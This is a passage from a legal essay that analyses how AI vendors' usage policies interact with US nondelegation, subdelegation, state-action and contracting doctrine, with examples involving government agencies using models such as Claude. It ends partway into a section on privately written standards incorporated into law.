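Judges and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution this doctrine comes from, and the answer affects who could use it against a usage policy. The Sixth Circuit relied on the clauses that give legislative, executive and judicial power to the three branches of the federal government. Sutton reasoned that if the branches may not trade those powers among themselves, they may not hand them unchecked to a company that voters cannot remove. This reasoning fits a horseracing regulator well, but it fits a city police department less well because those clauses do not divide power within a city or state.

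The neighbours' cases and much of *Carter Coal* relied instead on due process, which protects people from arbitrary or self-interested decisions about their liberty and property. Due process binds cities, but a government agency generally cannot claim due process rights of its own, so the claim would have to come from someone like a benefits claimant. She would have trouble challenging a human review requirement, because it gives her more protection than the law does.

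In a 2023 article, the law professor Alexander Volokh called the separate federal doctrine for private delegations a myth. He argued that the ordinary nondelegation rule, which requires Congress to give an "intelligible principle" to whoever receives its power, treats public and private recipients alike, and that due process and other parts of the Constitution deal with problems such as bias. His account explains the early cases well, since the Court in *Carter Coal* did not separate delegation from due process. It fits *Consumers' Research* less easily, because the Court first found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and then asked separately whether the private company was subordinate to the FCC. That second step could still be read as a finding that the company had received no power at all, which would not require a special rule for private parties.

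Other critics want stricter limits. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that when Congress gives government power to a private body, that body's directors must be appointed the way federal officers are. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in the horseracing case because the government had neither created the Authority nor chosen its board. Even if the Supreme Court accepted the argument, it would not affect ordinary vendors. The CDC's use of Claude, for example, would not require the Senate to confirm Anthropic's directors.

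Brown (2016), in *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, objected to a gap in the doctrine that matters more for usage policies. She pointed out that the doctrine tested what Congress gave away but not what agencies gave away, so agencies could avoid it through "a contract handing off rulemaking powers." Her main example was an Obama administration rule on power plant emissions, which she said two private lawyers and a scientist had initially crafted. *Consumers' Research* seems to have narrowed the gap, because the Court asked who was in control even though the FCC, not Congress, had appointed the company that ran the telephone fund. But that company was helping to set charges that other businesses had to pay, whereas an agency that accepts a usage policy gives up some of its own freedom to act. Whether it may do so depends mainly on the statute that gave the agency its powers.

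## Whether an agency may contract away its own discretion

A statute that assigns a decision to an agency does not necessarily let the agency pass that decision to someone else. Courts judge this practice, called subdelegation, mainly by reading the statute. A challenger who failed to show an unconstitutional delegation could therefore still win by showing that Congress wanted the agency itself to decide.

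### Taking advice and handing over the decision

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. The FCC had to decide which parts, considering whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. Courts had rejected its first two attempts, the second partly because it treated every local market alike. State utility commissions knew those markets better than the FCC did. In 2003 the FCC therefore made a provisional national finding about switches, the machines that route calls, and let each state commission make exceptions. A company that objected to a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to give one.

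The court struck the arrangement down. An agency's leaders may ordinarily leave decisions to their staff, because the agency remains responsible for the result, but they may not leave decisions to outsiders, whether private companies or other governments, without "affirmative evidence of authority to do so." The FCC argued that Congress had not forbidden the arrangement, but the court held that Congress's silence did not authorize it. The judges worried that the public would not know whom to hold accountable, and that outsiders might pursue goals at odds with the statute.

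An agency may still hire a contractor to gather facts, or ask outsiders for recommendations as long as it doesn't "rubber-stamp" them. It can also make someone else's consent a condition of a permit, if that consent is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision. For example, the federal superintendent of the Fire Island seashore issued vehicle permits only to people who already had one from the neighbouring town.

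Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, suggests that the FCC might have saved its plan by asking the states for recommendations and then making each decision itself, even if it accepted nearly every recommendation. Stephenson, who clerked for the opinion's author when the court decided the case, admires the ruling but doubts that it explains every precedent. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit let a federal board certify pension actuaries who passed a private society's exam instead of the board's own. The same year, the Supreme Court let states decide whether a father out of work because of a labour dispute counted as unemployed under a federal benefits programme. The results may differ because the statutes in those cases required officials to set standards, whereas the 1996 Act required the FCC to make a particular determination.

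Stephenson also notes that the court gave no weight to expertise, although the FCC's main argument was that the states had local knowledge. This weakens the position of AI vendors, whose best argument for having a say in how an agency uses a model is that they understand the model better than the agency does.

### Work reserved for officials

Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten federal purchasing rules, also forbids agencies to use contracts for "inherently governmental functions." Its examples include directly conducting criminal investigations, commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and deciding how regulations apply.

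The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's Policy Letter 11-01 (2011) adopts a statutory definition of "inherently governmental function" that covers value judgments made for the government, including judgments about who is entitled to money. Under the letter, a contractor may exercise some discretion if an official can override its decisions, but it may not become so involved that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision.

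These rules were a response to contractors who did too much of the government's work, but they are also relevant to usage policies. Part 7 requires an agency to determine in writing, before it seeks bids for services, that none of the work is inherently governmental. That assessment should emphasize how far "conditions and facts restrict the discretionary authority" of the officials who will use the contractor's services or products. A usage policy is a condition of this kind, even though a vendor that forbids police to rank tips with its model isn't investigating anyone itself. An agency that followed the wording closely would therefore read the policy before looking for a vendor. It should be able to get a copy, because White House guidance from December 2025 requires AI vendors to give agencies their acceptable-use policies, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding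 Federal AI Oversight*.

The rule reserving certain work for officials is a weaker legal barrier than it sounds. It covers contracts for services, and an agency might argue that a software subscription is a product. The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that even if a court found a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out. Parts of the rule may also need renewing. The law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a June 2026 proposal under which any section of the FAR that no statute requires would expire after four years unless officials renewed it.

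### Promises that bind later governments

A usage policy may also commit an agency to something its next leaders will regret. In 1867 Mississippi's legislature chartered a company to run a lottery for 25 years, in return for $5,000 for a university, $1,000 a year and a small share of the receipts. The following year a convention drafted a new state constitution that banned lotteries. The company objected that the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, but the US Supreme Court ruled against it in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that officials could not give away or sell "the discretion of those that are to come after them." He reasoned that a state could bind itself about property but not about its power to govern. Lawyers call the powers a government cannot bargain away its reserved powers.

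State courts make a similar distinction for cities. A council can usually bind its successors when it buys equipment or water, but not when it makes promises about how the city will govern. A police department that subscribes to an AI service does both, because it makes an ordinary purchase that comes with a promise about how officers will work.

A government can, however, promise to bear the cost if it changes the law. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count an intangible asset, "supervisory goodwill," towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended the practice in 1989. Three institutions sued, including two that regulators had seized for having too little capital. In *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they were entitled to damages. Justice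 David Souter reasoned in the lead opinion that the contracts left Congress free to change the law and only settled who would pay if it did. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought this reasoning was too simple, since virtually every contract about future conduct makes someone liable for not performing. He presumed that governments do not promise to limit their own lawmaking unless they do so in unmistakable terms, and thought the regulators had made such a promise.

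The government's other defence in *Winstar* was the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it owes nothing when a "public and general" law happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. Souter and two other justices thought the 1989 law did not qualify, because a substantial effect was to release the government from its own bad bargains.

If Congress ordered federal investigators to rank all tips with AI, a vendor's ban on that use could not invalidate the order. If investigators then used the vendor's model in breach of the ban, the government would have a better defence if the order came from a general law about handling tips than if it came from a law cancelling restrictions in contracts the government had already signed. But the vendor would probably close the account, and these doctrines would do little to help the government with that. Mississippi could shut down a lottery, and Congress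 could rewrite the capital rules, without needing anything further from the companies, but an agency that wants to keep using a model on a vendor's servers needs the vendor to keep running it.

English courts may treat an agency's promise to give up its discretion as void. In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), an appeal from Scotland, harbour trustees had a statutory power to take land for harbour works. To reduce the compensation they owed Oswald, they offered never to build on his former land in a way that would cut off the rest of his property from the harbour. The House of Lords held that the trustees could not bind themselves and their successors to give up a power that Parliament had granted for the public good. English lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion.

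The rule has limits, because nearly every contract restricts what a public body can do later. In *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co v Southport Corporation* (1926), the House of Lords upheld an electricity company's promise not to charge more than the neighbouring town did, even though the company's statutory powers allowed higher prices. The promise affected how the company ran its business but was compatible with the purpose of those powers. Most software licences resemble the electricity contract more than the harbour trustees' offer.

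### Three terms compared

Suppose a federal investigative agency is choosing among three contracts for the same model. The first contains a fixed ban on using the model to rank tips from the public. The second forbids "surveillance" and lets the vendor decide what the word covers. The third lets the agency rank tips only if the vendor approves the use in each investigation.

A fixed ban is the safest kind of term. An official can read it before signing and decide that the agency can manage without the banned use. The vendor makes no decision about any investigation, so its role is unlike that of the state commissions in *U.S. Telecom*. The agency can also end the contract if a new director disagrees with the ban. Fettering would be a concern mainly if the contract ran for many years and the agency could not end it early.

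An agency that accepts a ban the vendor may reinterpret does not know what it has agreed to. In the contract's second year, the vendor might decide that "surveillance" includes searching phone location data bought from brokers. GSA's terms require the agency's signature for a material change, but they might not help, because the text would be unchanged. The vendor would have made a new policy for part of the agency's work without any official agreeing to it.

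A court could still see this as a dispute about what the contract means. If the contract does not give the vendor the last word, a judge or a board of contract appeals decides what "surveillance" means, and the term works much like a fixed ban. The legal risk comes mostly from phrases such as "as determined by the vendor."

Case-by-case approval is the most vulnerable arrangement, because the vendor decides whether the agency may use the model in a particular investigation after the agency has concluded that the use is lawful and worthwhile. The state commissions did something similar when they applied the FCC's general standard to particular markets. But the FCC at least claimed that it could review their decisions, whereas no official can make a vendor approve a request. Case-by-case approval is also hard to reconcile with OFPP's view that an official should be able to override a contractor's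 exercise of discretion.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English court quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company dig gravel on good farmland. His policy was to allow such digging only if the agriculture minister did not object, and the court held that he had in effect let his colleague make the decision. If a minister may not give another minister a veto, an agency would have trouble defending a veto held by a software company.

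The vendor's best defence is the Fire Island permit. Stephenson compares that kind of condition to a zoning board's requirement that a homeowner get the neighbours' agreement before receiving an exception. The comparison is reasonable if the vendor's approval depends on what the model can do. A vendor that refuses because its model tends to invent details in witness statements is giving something close to expert advice. But if it refuses because it considers the investigation politically motivated, it is judging a question that Congress left to the agency. The Fire Island case also differs because the superintendent was deciding whether other people could drive on the seashore, while an agency that needs a vendor's approval has made its own work depend on an outsider's consent.

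The real-time exceptions that Emil Michael said Anthropic had offered the Pentagon would be an extreme form of subdelegation. They would let the agency do more than a flat ban would, but they would be harder to defend legally, because subdelegation doctrine is about who makes the decision, not how much the agency can do. OpenAI's requirement that it approve law enforcement uses would be easier to defend if OpenAI approved a type of use once, before the agency signed, because a seller may decide what to sell.

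### Declining to buy a capability

A vendor could answer all of these objections by saying that the agency has not surrendered any power, only declined to buy a capability. A police force that decides against buying a helicopter can still chase suspects by car. This answer is convincing for most purchases. A detective who may not use Claude to rank tips has the same legal powers as before. In *U.S. Telecom*, by contrast, a state commission's finding would have changed what telephone companies legally owed each other, and no company could have avoided the change by using different equipment.

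The vendor's answer is consistent with *Ayr Harbour*. The trustees there had promised not to use their statutory power over a piece of land at all, and the Lords held the promise void even though the trustees could have built elsewhere. A police force would make an equivalent promise if it agreed never to rank tips by any method, which usage policies don't ask it to do.

The answer is weaker when the agency can't use the other methods in practice. Detectives can sort forty tips by hand, but not four million. OFPP's letter directs agencies to keep enough staff and expertise to continue critical work themselves, or with another contractor, if a supplier defaults. An agency that let its analysts go after buying a model could not honestly claim to have kept that ability. A court might still see this as bad management rather than an unlawful transfer of power, unless a statute required the agency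 to use that system.

A restriction is hardest to defend as the agency's own purchasing choice when the vendor must approve each use. An agency that accepts a fixed ban has declined to buy something, but one that accepts an approval requirement has bought a model that can rank tips and may have planned its work around it. The vendor then decides each time whether the agency may use what it paid for.

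It is unclear who would bring such a challenge. A burglary victim whose case stalled would probably fail, because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that a private citizen has no legally recognized interest in the prosecution of someone else. The agency is more likely to raise the point. Officials cannot bind the federal government to promises they had no authority to make, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1947 that people who deal with the government bear that risk. If a vendor sued over an unapproved use, the agency could argue that its contracting officer had no authority to let the vendor decide how the agency used the model. If that argument succeeded, the agency would avoid paying damages, but the vendor would not have to restore the agency's access to the model.

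## When a vendor's conduct counts as the government's

A person harmed by a usage policy might sue the vendor for violating the Constitution. A benefits claimant, for example, could argue that a model's refusal denied her due process. She would first have to show that the refusal was "state action," because nearly all of the Constitution's limits apply only to government. The Fourteenth Amendment provides that no "State" may take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, so a private company that treats people unfairly doesn't violate it, though the company may break other laws.

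The Supreme Court has said that this rule leaves private people free to make choices that a government could not, and keeps governments from being held responsible for conduct they don't control. Both reasons favour vendors. If Anthropic had counted as part of the government when it set its limits, it would have struggled to claim the First Amendment protection that it won in California.

People who sue state and local officials over constitutional violations usually rely on 42 U.S.C. 1983, a civil rights law from 1871. It covers anyone who acts "under color of" state law, and courts generally interpret that phrase using the same tests they use for state action. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in 1991 that the Court's state action decisions "have not been a model of consistency."

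### How a private party becomes a state actor

A private party can become a state actor by doing something traditionally done only by governments, such as running an election. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over unpaid bills without, she said, proper notice or a hearing. Pennsylvania licensed and regulated the company, which had filed its terms of service, including its right to disconnect customers, with a state commission. The Supreme Court held that the company owed her no due process because supplying electricity was not traditionally a job for the state alone and the state had not ordered the disconnection.

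The Court applied the same test in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access television channels. The nonprofit broadcast a film that criticized it, then suspended the two producers, who sued under the First Amendment. The Court ruled against them 5–4, reasoning that hosting other people's speech is not an exclusively governmental activity and that the city's choice of operator was like a government contract or licence, which does not make a company a state actor. An AI vendor would have an even easier case, since governments have never been the only suppliers of software. Although criminal investigation is a traditional government function, the police, rather than the vendor, carry it out.

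A private decision can also count as the state's if the state compelled or strongly encouraged it. In the Supreme Court case *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients in private New York nursing homes objected that homes and doctors could move them to cheaper facilities without a hearing. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, paid for their care. The state regulated the homes, paid for more than 90% of their patients and cut benefits after a transfer. The Court still did not treat the transfers as state action, because doctors decided on them by their own professional standards. "Mere approval of or acquiescence in" a private party's initiative was not enough. An agency that accepts a vendor's usage policy has usually only approved it. If the agency instead told the vendor to make the model refuse questions about a particular protest, the refusals could count as the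 government's.

A vendor's conduct can also count as the government's if the vendor acts jointly with officials. In 1977 Edmondson Oil sued the operator of a Virginia truck stop over a debt. It told a court clerk, without the operator present, that the operator might dispose of his property to avoid paying. The clerk issued a writ of attachment, and the county sheriff used it to keep him from disposing of the property until a judge dismissed the attachment 34 days later. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.*, decided the same day as *Blum*, the Supreme Court held that the company had become a state actor by taking part in the seizure with state officials. A vendor, however, can close an account without help from officials.

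A private organization may also be so entwined with government that courts treat it as public. Tennessee's high school athletic association was nominally private, but 84% of its members were public schools and public school officials ran it. The association punished a private school, Brentwood Academy, over a recruiting letter, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the Constitution applied to the association's actions.

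Finally, a corporation can be part of the government even if its charter states otherwise. Michael Lebron had contracted to put up a billboard display in New York's Penn Station, but Amtrak rejected it because it was political. Congress had stated in the law creating Amtrak that it was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (1995), the Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak anyway, because Congress had created it for public purposes and the president appointed most of its board. No government created Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or appoints their directors.

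### The coach, the university and the NCAA

The closest precedent for a usage policy concerns the suspension of a college basketball coach. Jerry Tarkanian became head coach at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), a state university, in 1973. In 1977 his team won 29 of its 32 games, but that September the university told him that it was suspending him.

The decision began with the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), a private association of about 960 public and private colleges that vote on its rules and agree to enforce them. After a long investigation and four days of hearings, an NCAA committee found 38 violations at UNLV, ten of them by Tarkanian. It put the team on probation for two years and threatened further penalties unless the university removed him from its athletic programme for that period.

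UNLV had investigated Tarkanian itself, with help from Nevada's attorney general, and concluded that he was innocent. The university's vice president held another hearing and doubted some of the NCAA's evidence. The president removed Tarkanian after the vice president gave him three options: keep Tarkanian and risk heavier penalties, leave the NCAA, or recognize the university's "delegation to the NCAA of the power to act as ultimate ..." and remove him even if UNLV thought the NCAA was wrong.

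Nevada's courts held that UNLV and the NCAA had both denied Tarkanian due process. UNLV, which had wanted to keep him, did not appeal. The NCAA did, and in *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the NCAA was not a state actor.

Justice John Paul Stevens called the case a "mirror image" of the usual one, in which a private party does the harm and the court asks whether the state was involved enough to share responsibility. Here the state university had suspended the coach, and the Court had to decide whether the university's compliance with a private association's rules made the association's conduct count as the state's.

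Stevens held that UNLV acted as the state when it adopted the NCAA's rules, but that this did not make the NCAA part of the state. Hundreds of colleges, most of them outside Nevada, had made the rules. Stevens compared the NCAA to the American Bar Association, whose model code of conduct Arizona's Supreme Court had adopted for the state's lawyers. Arizona was responsible for enforcing the code, but writing it had not made the association part of Arizona's government. The Arizona court could replace the code, and UNLV could replace the NCAA's rules by leaving the NCAA.

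UNLV also had not given the NCAA any power over its employees. The NCAA could not subpoena witnesses or discipline Tarkanian directly, and could only penalize the university. The NCAA and UNLV had also been opponents for years, which made it hard to describe them as partners. Tarkanian replied that a university with a serious basketball team could not realistically leave the NCAA. Stevens doubted this because UNLV had alternatives, even if they were "unpalatable". He added that even a monopolist does not act under color of state law merely because it imposes its will on a state agency by refusing to deal with it.

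Justice Byron White dissented, relying on *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980), in which the Court had held that people accused of bribing a judge to issue an injunction were state actors, although only the judge could issue it. White argued that UNLV and the NCAA had likewise acted together, because they had agreed that the NCAA's rules would govern, that the NCAA would hold the hearings and that its findings would bind the university. He thought it did not matter that UNLV could have withdrawn from the agreement, because it never did. He added that although the NCAA had let UNLV argue its side, the university still did what it had agreed to do.

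White's account is closer to how UNLV made the decision, since its vice president thought he had to accept findings he doubted. But the comparison to the bribery in *Dennis* is strained, because the people there made a corrupt bargain aimed at one victim, while UNLV had joined an association with general rules. Stevens's approach also left Tarkanian a constitutional claim against the university, which he had already won.

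The state court's injunction kept the suspension from taking effect, and the NCAA eventually punished UNLV instead by keeping it out of the 1992 national tournament. An agency could likewise lose its account if a court ordered it to do something that its vendor prohibited.

### A vendor in the NCAA's position

A vendor has some advantages over the NCAA in arguing that its conduct is not the government's. A police department has no vote on Anthropic's rules, whereas UNLV had one on the NCAA's. Customers around the world accept the same usage policy, so the policy would be hard to attribute to any one state. An agency can also leave a vendor more easily than UNLV could leave the NCAA, because several companies sell AI models but no other association could have offered UNLV comparable competition.

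The Pentagon and Anthropic were at odds, as UNLV and the NCAA had been. Anthropic cooperated much more closely with the CDC, but helping a customer use a product is far from the joint seizure in *Lugar*.

The comparison with *Tarkanian* is weakest when the model refuses a request. The NCAA could act against Tarkanian only through the university, which had time to hold a hearing and consider its options. A refusal can stop work on a claimant's file before any official has decided anything. The vendor has then taken the decisive step, so a court would ask the usual question of whether the state authorized, compelled or joined in the refusal. The state usually will not have done so, and *Jackson* would then probably protect the vendor even though the reasoning in *Tarkanian* would not.

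White's theory could matter if an agency agreed to treat a vendor's findings about a citizen as final. A county might, for example, automatically deny any claim that the vendor found to include forged documents. Five justices rejected White's theory, but here the vendor would be deciding a question about a person's legal entitlement on the county's behalf. That is closer to *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under a state contract was a state actor.

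### Software companies that work inside an agency

At least one court has treated software companies as state actors. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that automatically decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Failing to return a questionnaire was enough for a fraud finding. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Claimants sued officials and contractors, including FAST Enterprises, which had supplied and configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions, which had helped manage the project.

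In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected FAST's argument that it had merely provided software under a contract. Both companies' employees worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. FAST had also agreed to train the agency's staff and write templates for its letters to claimants. Judge David Lawson held that these ties went far beyond an ordinary contract and that the companies were entwined with the agency, even if they lacked the final say.

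Part of his reasoning is hard to follow, because he set aside the public function test as irrelevant but then cited the state's traditional role in administering unemployment benefits as a reason for his ruling. The evidence about daily work is more convincing. Judged on that evidence, a vendor that sells a county ordinary access to a model would not count as a state actor, because it doesn't place staff in the county's office or help produce its letters. A prime contractor that builds the county's benefits system around the model might do both. The company most likely to count as a state actor is therefore often not the one that wrote the usage policy.

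Some scholars want courts to go further. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, proposed holding AI vendors liable under the existing tests when their systems help cause constitutional violations. *The Blueprint for a Civil Rights Lawsuit against Government Surveillance Contractors* (2026) argues similarly for suing companies such as Palantir, which combines data from many sources, and the face recognition firm Clearview AI. Both arguments apply better to products designed for government decisions or surveillance than to general-purpose models. No court appears to have held that a usage policy makes the developer of a general-purpose model a state actor.

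Even a finding of state action would do little to help a plaintiff suing a vendor that works for a federal agency. Section 1983 covers people who act under state law. The Supreme Court has allowed a few damages claims against individual federal officers that no statute authorizes, known as *Bivens* claims, but in 2001 it refused to allow them against private corporations.

A federal contractor may escape liability if it did what the government lawfully told it to do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this is a defence at trial and not an immunity from being sued, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). Detainees had sued the contractor in that case, the detention company GEO Group, over its labour policies. The trial court found that immigration officials had not explicitly required those policies,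 as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* reported. A vendor that enforces its own usage policy would have the same difficulty using this defence, because the government did not tell it to adopt the policy.

### A benefits application that stalls

A woman applies to her county for food assistance and attaches a police report about her former partner's violence. The county uses an AI model to prepare files for its caseworkers. The model declines to summarize the report, and her application sits untouched for two months.

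A constitutional claim against the vendor would probably fail for lack of state action. She might do better with a negligence claim, which does not require state action. In spring 2025 a federal judge in North Carolina let such a claim proceed against Tyler Technologies, which supplies the state's electronic court system. Thirteen people blamed the software for wrongful arrests or extra time in jail. The Assembly reported, citing the judge's order, that jails had held 66 people too long within four days of the system's launch in Mecklenburg County. The judge found it plausible that Tyler owed the plaintiffs a duty of care, but Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* quotes his warning that this finding was preliminary.

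The applicant's negligence claim would be weaker. Tyler's customers were courts, and an error in an arrest warrant could obviously put someone in jail. Her vendor sells a general-purpose model and may not know that the county uses it for food assistance. She has also lost money rather than her liberty, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

Her best claim is against the public officials who run the programme. Federal law generally requires states to provide food assistance to eligible households within 30 days of an application, whatever software the county uses. She could ask a court to order a decision on her application. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for individuals to enforce the conditions of federal grants through section 1983, so she might have to use a state procedure instead.

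Due process may help her less than it would help someone already receiving benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, but it has never squarely held that a first-time applicant has the same protection.

She would also struggle to get damages from individual officials. Qualified immunity protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the last two Michigan officials in the MiDAS case. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had made clear that this was inadequate. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending. Private companies usually cannot claim this immunity, so a contractor that counts as a state actor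 can be more exposed to damages than the officials it worked for.

### Personal data the vendor sees

A witness to a shooting gives the police a statement. A detective pastes it into an AI model, the vendor's safety checks flag the violent content, and a vendor employee reads the witness's name and address.

The witness might call this an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, but the vendor was checking for violations of its own policy. Federal appeals courts have mostly rejected similar claims against internet companies that scan users' files for child sexual abuse images on their own initiative, even though federal law requires the companies to report what they find. The outcome could be different if the police had asked the vendor to watch for particular names and report back, because the vendor would then be searching on behalf of the police.

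She has a more promising claim against the vendor under state privacy law, if her state has a suitable statute. Drivers in California are suing Flock, which runs licence plate cameras for police, for allegedly sharing their data with federal and out-of-state agencies without a compliant privacy policy. Bursor & Fisher (2026), a law firm that represents the drivers, says the case relies on a state law specifically about plate readers. Few states have a similar law for text that an agency sends to an AI model.

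The witness could also sue the city for disclosing her statement. Two drivers sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its use of plate readers in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), a section 1983 case in which the court had to decide whether they had standing and whether the programme was constitutional. She too would have to show a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court has never definitively recognized a constitutional right to keep such information private.

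If a federal agency had disclosed the statement, she might use the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers many federal records and generally extends to contractors that operate record systems for an agency. But she would have to sue the agency, not the vendor, and to recover damages she would need to prove an intentional or wilful violation and a financial loss. More basically, she will probably never learn that anyone at the vendor read her statement.

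### A use the vendor prohibited

A detective uses Claude to rank tips, although Anthropic bans this use. The top-ranked tip is false, and the police arrest an innocent man.

The arrested man can sue the detective and the city under section 1983 for an arrest without probable cause. Whether the detective followed Anthropic's policy does not settle whether the arrest was lawful, because the Fourth Amendment has its own standard. The detective may have qualified immunity. The city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the arrest, or if it showed deliberate indifference by failing to train its officers. The ban could be useful evidence against the city, which had accepted a contract that prohibited this use of the model.

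Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition search. The report on the search carried a warning that the match was not probable cause for an arrest. Williams sued the city, the police chief and a detective, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based solely on face recognition results.

A claim against Anthropic would be much harder. The company had forbidden the use, so he could not easily describe Anthropic as a joint participant in his arrest. In a negligence case, Anthropic would cite the ban as proof that it had taken care. He might answer that the company knew police were ignoring the ban and did nothing, but he would need evidence. He probably could not enforce the policy as a contract either. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that clinics could not sue drug makers for breaking pricing agreements with the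 federal government, even though the agreements existed for the clinics' benefit.

### What the agency still owes

In all three examples, the vendor probably owes the injured person no constitutional duty, and the agency can blame the vendor's model, staff or terms. Crawford and Schultz call the result an "accountability gap." Michigan officials tried this defence in the MiDAS litigation. According to the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019), the Sixth Circuit rebuked them for blaming a faulty program that they were "implementing, overseeing and continuing."

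The agency's own duties close much of this gap. Under *Tarkanian*, UNLV had to give its coach due process regardless of what it had promised the NCAA. In *West*, the Court likewise said that a state that hires private doctors still owes prisoners adequate medical care. A benefits office therefore cannot use a vendor's refusal as a reason to miss a deadline or skip a hearing. It has to notice the refusal and give the file to a caseworker.

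Agencies also keep other public duties when they buy a vendor's product. According to EFF, a trial court in Skagit County, Washington, held that images from Flock's cameras were public records even though the company stored them. In the North Carolina case, the judge let a claim proceed against Mecklenburg's sheriff for failing to train deputies on the new court software.

A state may also have to pay. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud through MiDAS could seek damages from the state under its own constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. By then the federal case had been running for five years. But many states don't allow such claims, and because states are immune from damages suits in federal court, an injured person in those states could get little more than an order requiring the state to change its future conduct.

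The agency also has only the duties it had before it bought an AI model. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence or to enforce the law on their behalf. A burglary victim therefore has no constitutional claim against the police department if the case stalls because a usage policy bars the police from ranking tips with Claude.

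People who do have a claim must still find out what went wrong, and the agency and its supplier may each hold part of the evidence. The plaintiffs in the North Carolina case told the judge in March 2026 that Tyler had produced "virtually nothing" in five months and then hundreds of thousands of documents at the last minute. In May they accused a sheriff's office of withholding records, according to Law360's *Chaplin et al v. Rowe et al* (2026). A benefits applicant with one stalled file would also have to seek records from both the agency and its supplier, probably without a class of fellow plaintiffs to share the cost.

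## What happened when privately written standards became law

American lawmakers have used privately written rules as law for more than a century, most familiarly in building and electrical codes. A code published by an association of engineers isn't binding until a legislature or agency cites it in a statute or regulation and requires people to follow it, which is called incorporation by reference. This practice has gone wrong in several ways, and lawmakers have fixed some of them. Their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when the state works under privately written rules.

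### From the committee to the regulation

Suppose the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wants employers to supply helmets that meet a private standard. A committee of helmet makers, employers, testing laboratories and safety specialists has already drafted the standard, invited comments, answered objections and voted. The finished text carries a date, and employers are not yet required to follow it.

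OSHA chooses an edition of the standard, such as the 2014 one, and publishes a proposed rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure for citing outside documents. The proposal must summarize the standard and explain how people can get a copy. Anyone may then comment, and OSHA has to respond to significant comments. It may still adopt only part of the standard or drop the proposal.

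OSHA asks the director of the Federal Register for approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication. The director checks that the office has a copy of the standard on file, that the people affected can reasonably obtain one, and that the regulation gives the standard's title, date, edition and publisher. OSHA remains responsible for judging whether the helmets are safe. Once the rule takes effect, an OSHA inspector can cite an employer for supplying helmets that don't meet the standard. The employer can contest the citation before an independent commission and then in court.

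Cities often give private standards legal force indirectly, by adopting a code that cites them. ASTM International, a nonprofit standards body, writes standards for the steel and aluminium used in construction. Another private body, the International Code Council, cites them in its International Building Code, which Philadelphia and many other places have adopted (LawNext, *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use*, 2026). A contractor in Philadelphia can therefore be legally bound by a steel standard that does not appear by name in the city's own laws.

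In November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* listed 8,719 different standards in federal regulations. It had 20,562 records, because agencies cite many standards more than once. The count is approximate because it includes some of the government's own documents, such as the Postal Service's mailing manuals, and omits several large categories of aviation and air quality rules.

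### What the government expects of the authors

Congress made private standards the default in the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. Federal agencies must use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out objectives the agencies have set. An agency may use other standards if following this rule would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

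OMB defines a consensus standards body in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016). The body's process must have five attributes:

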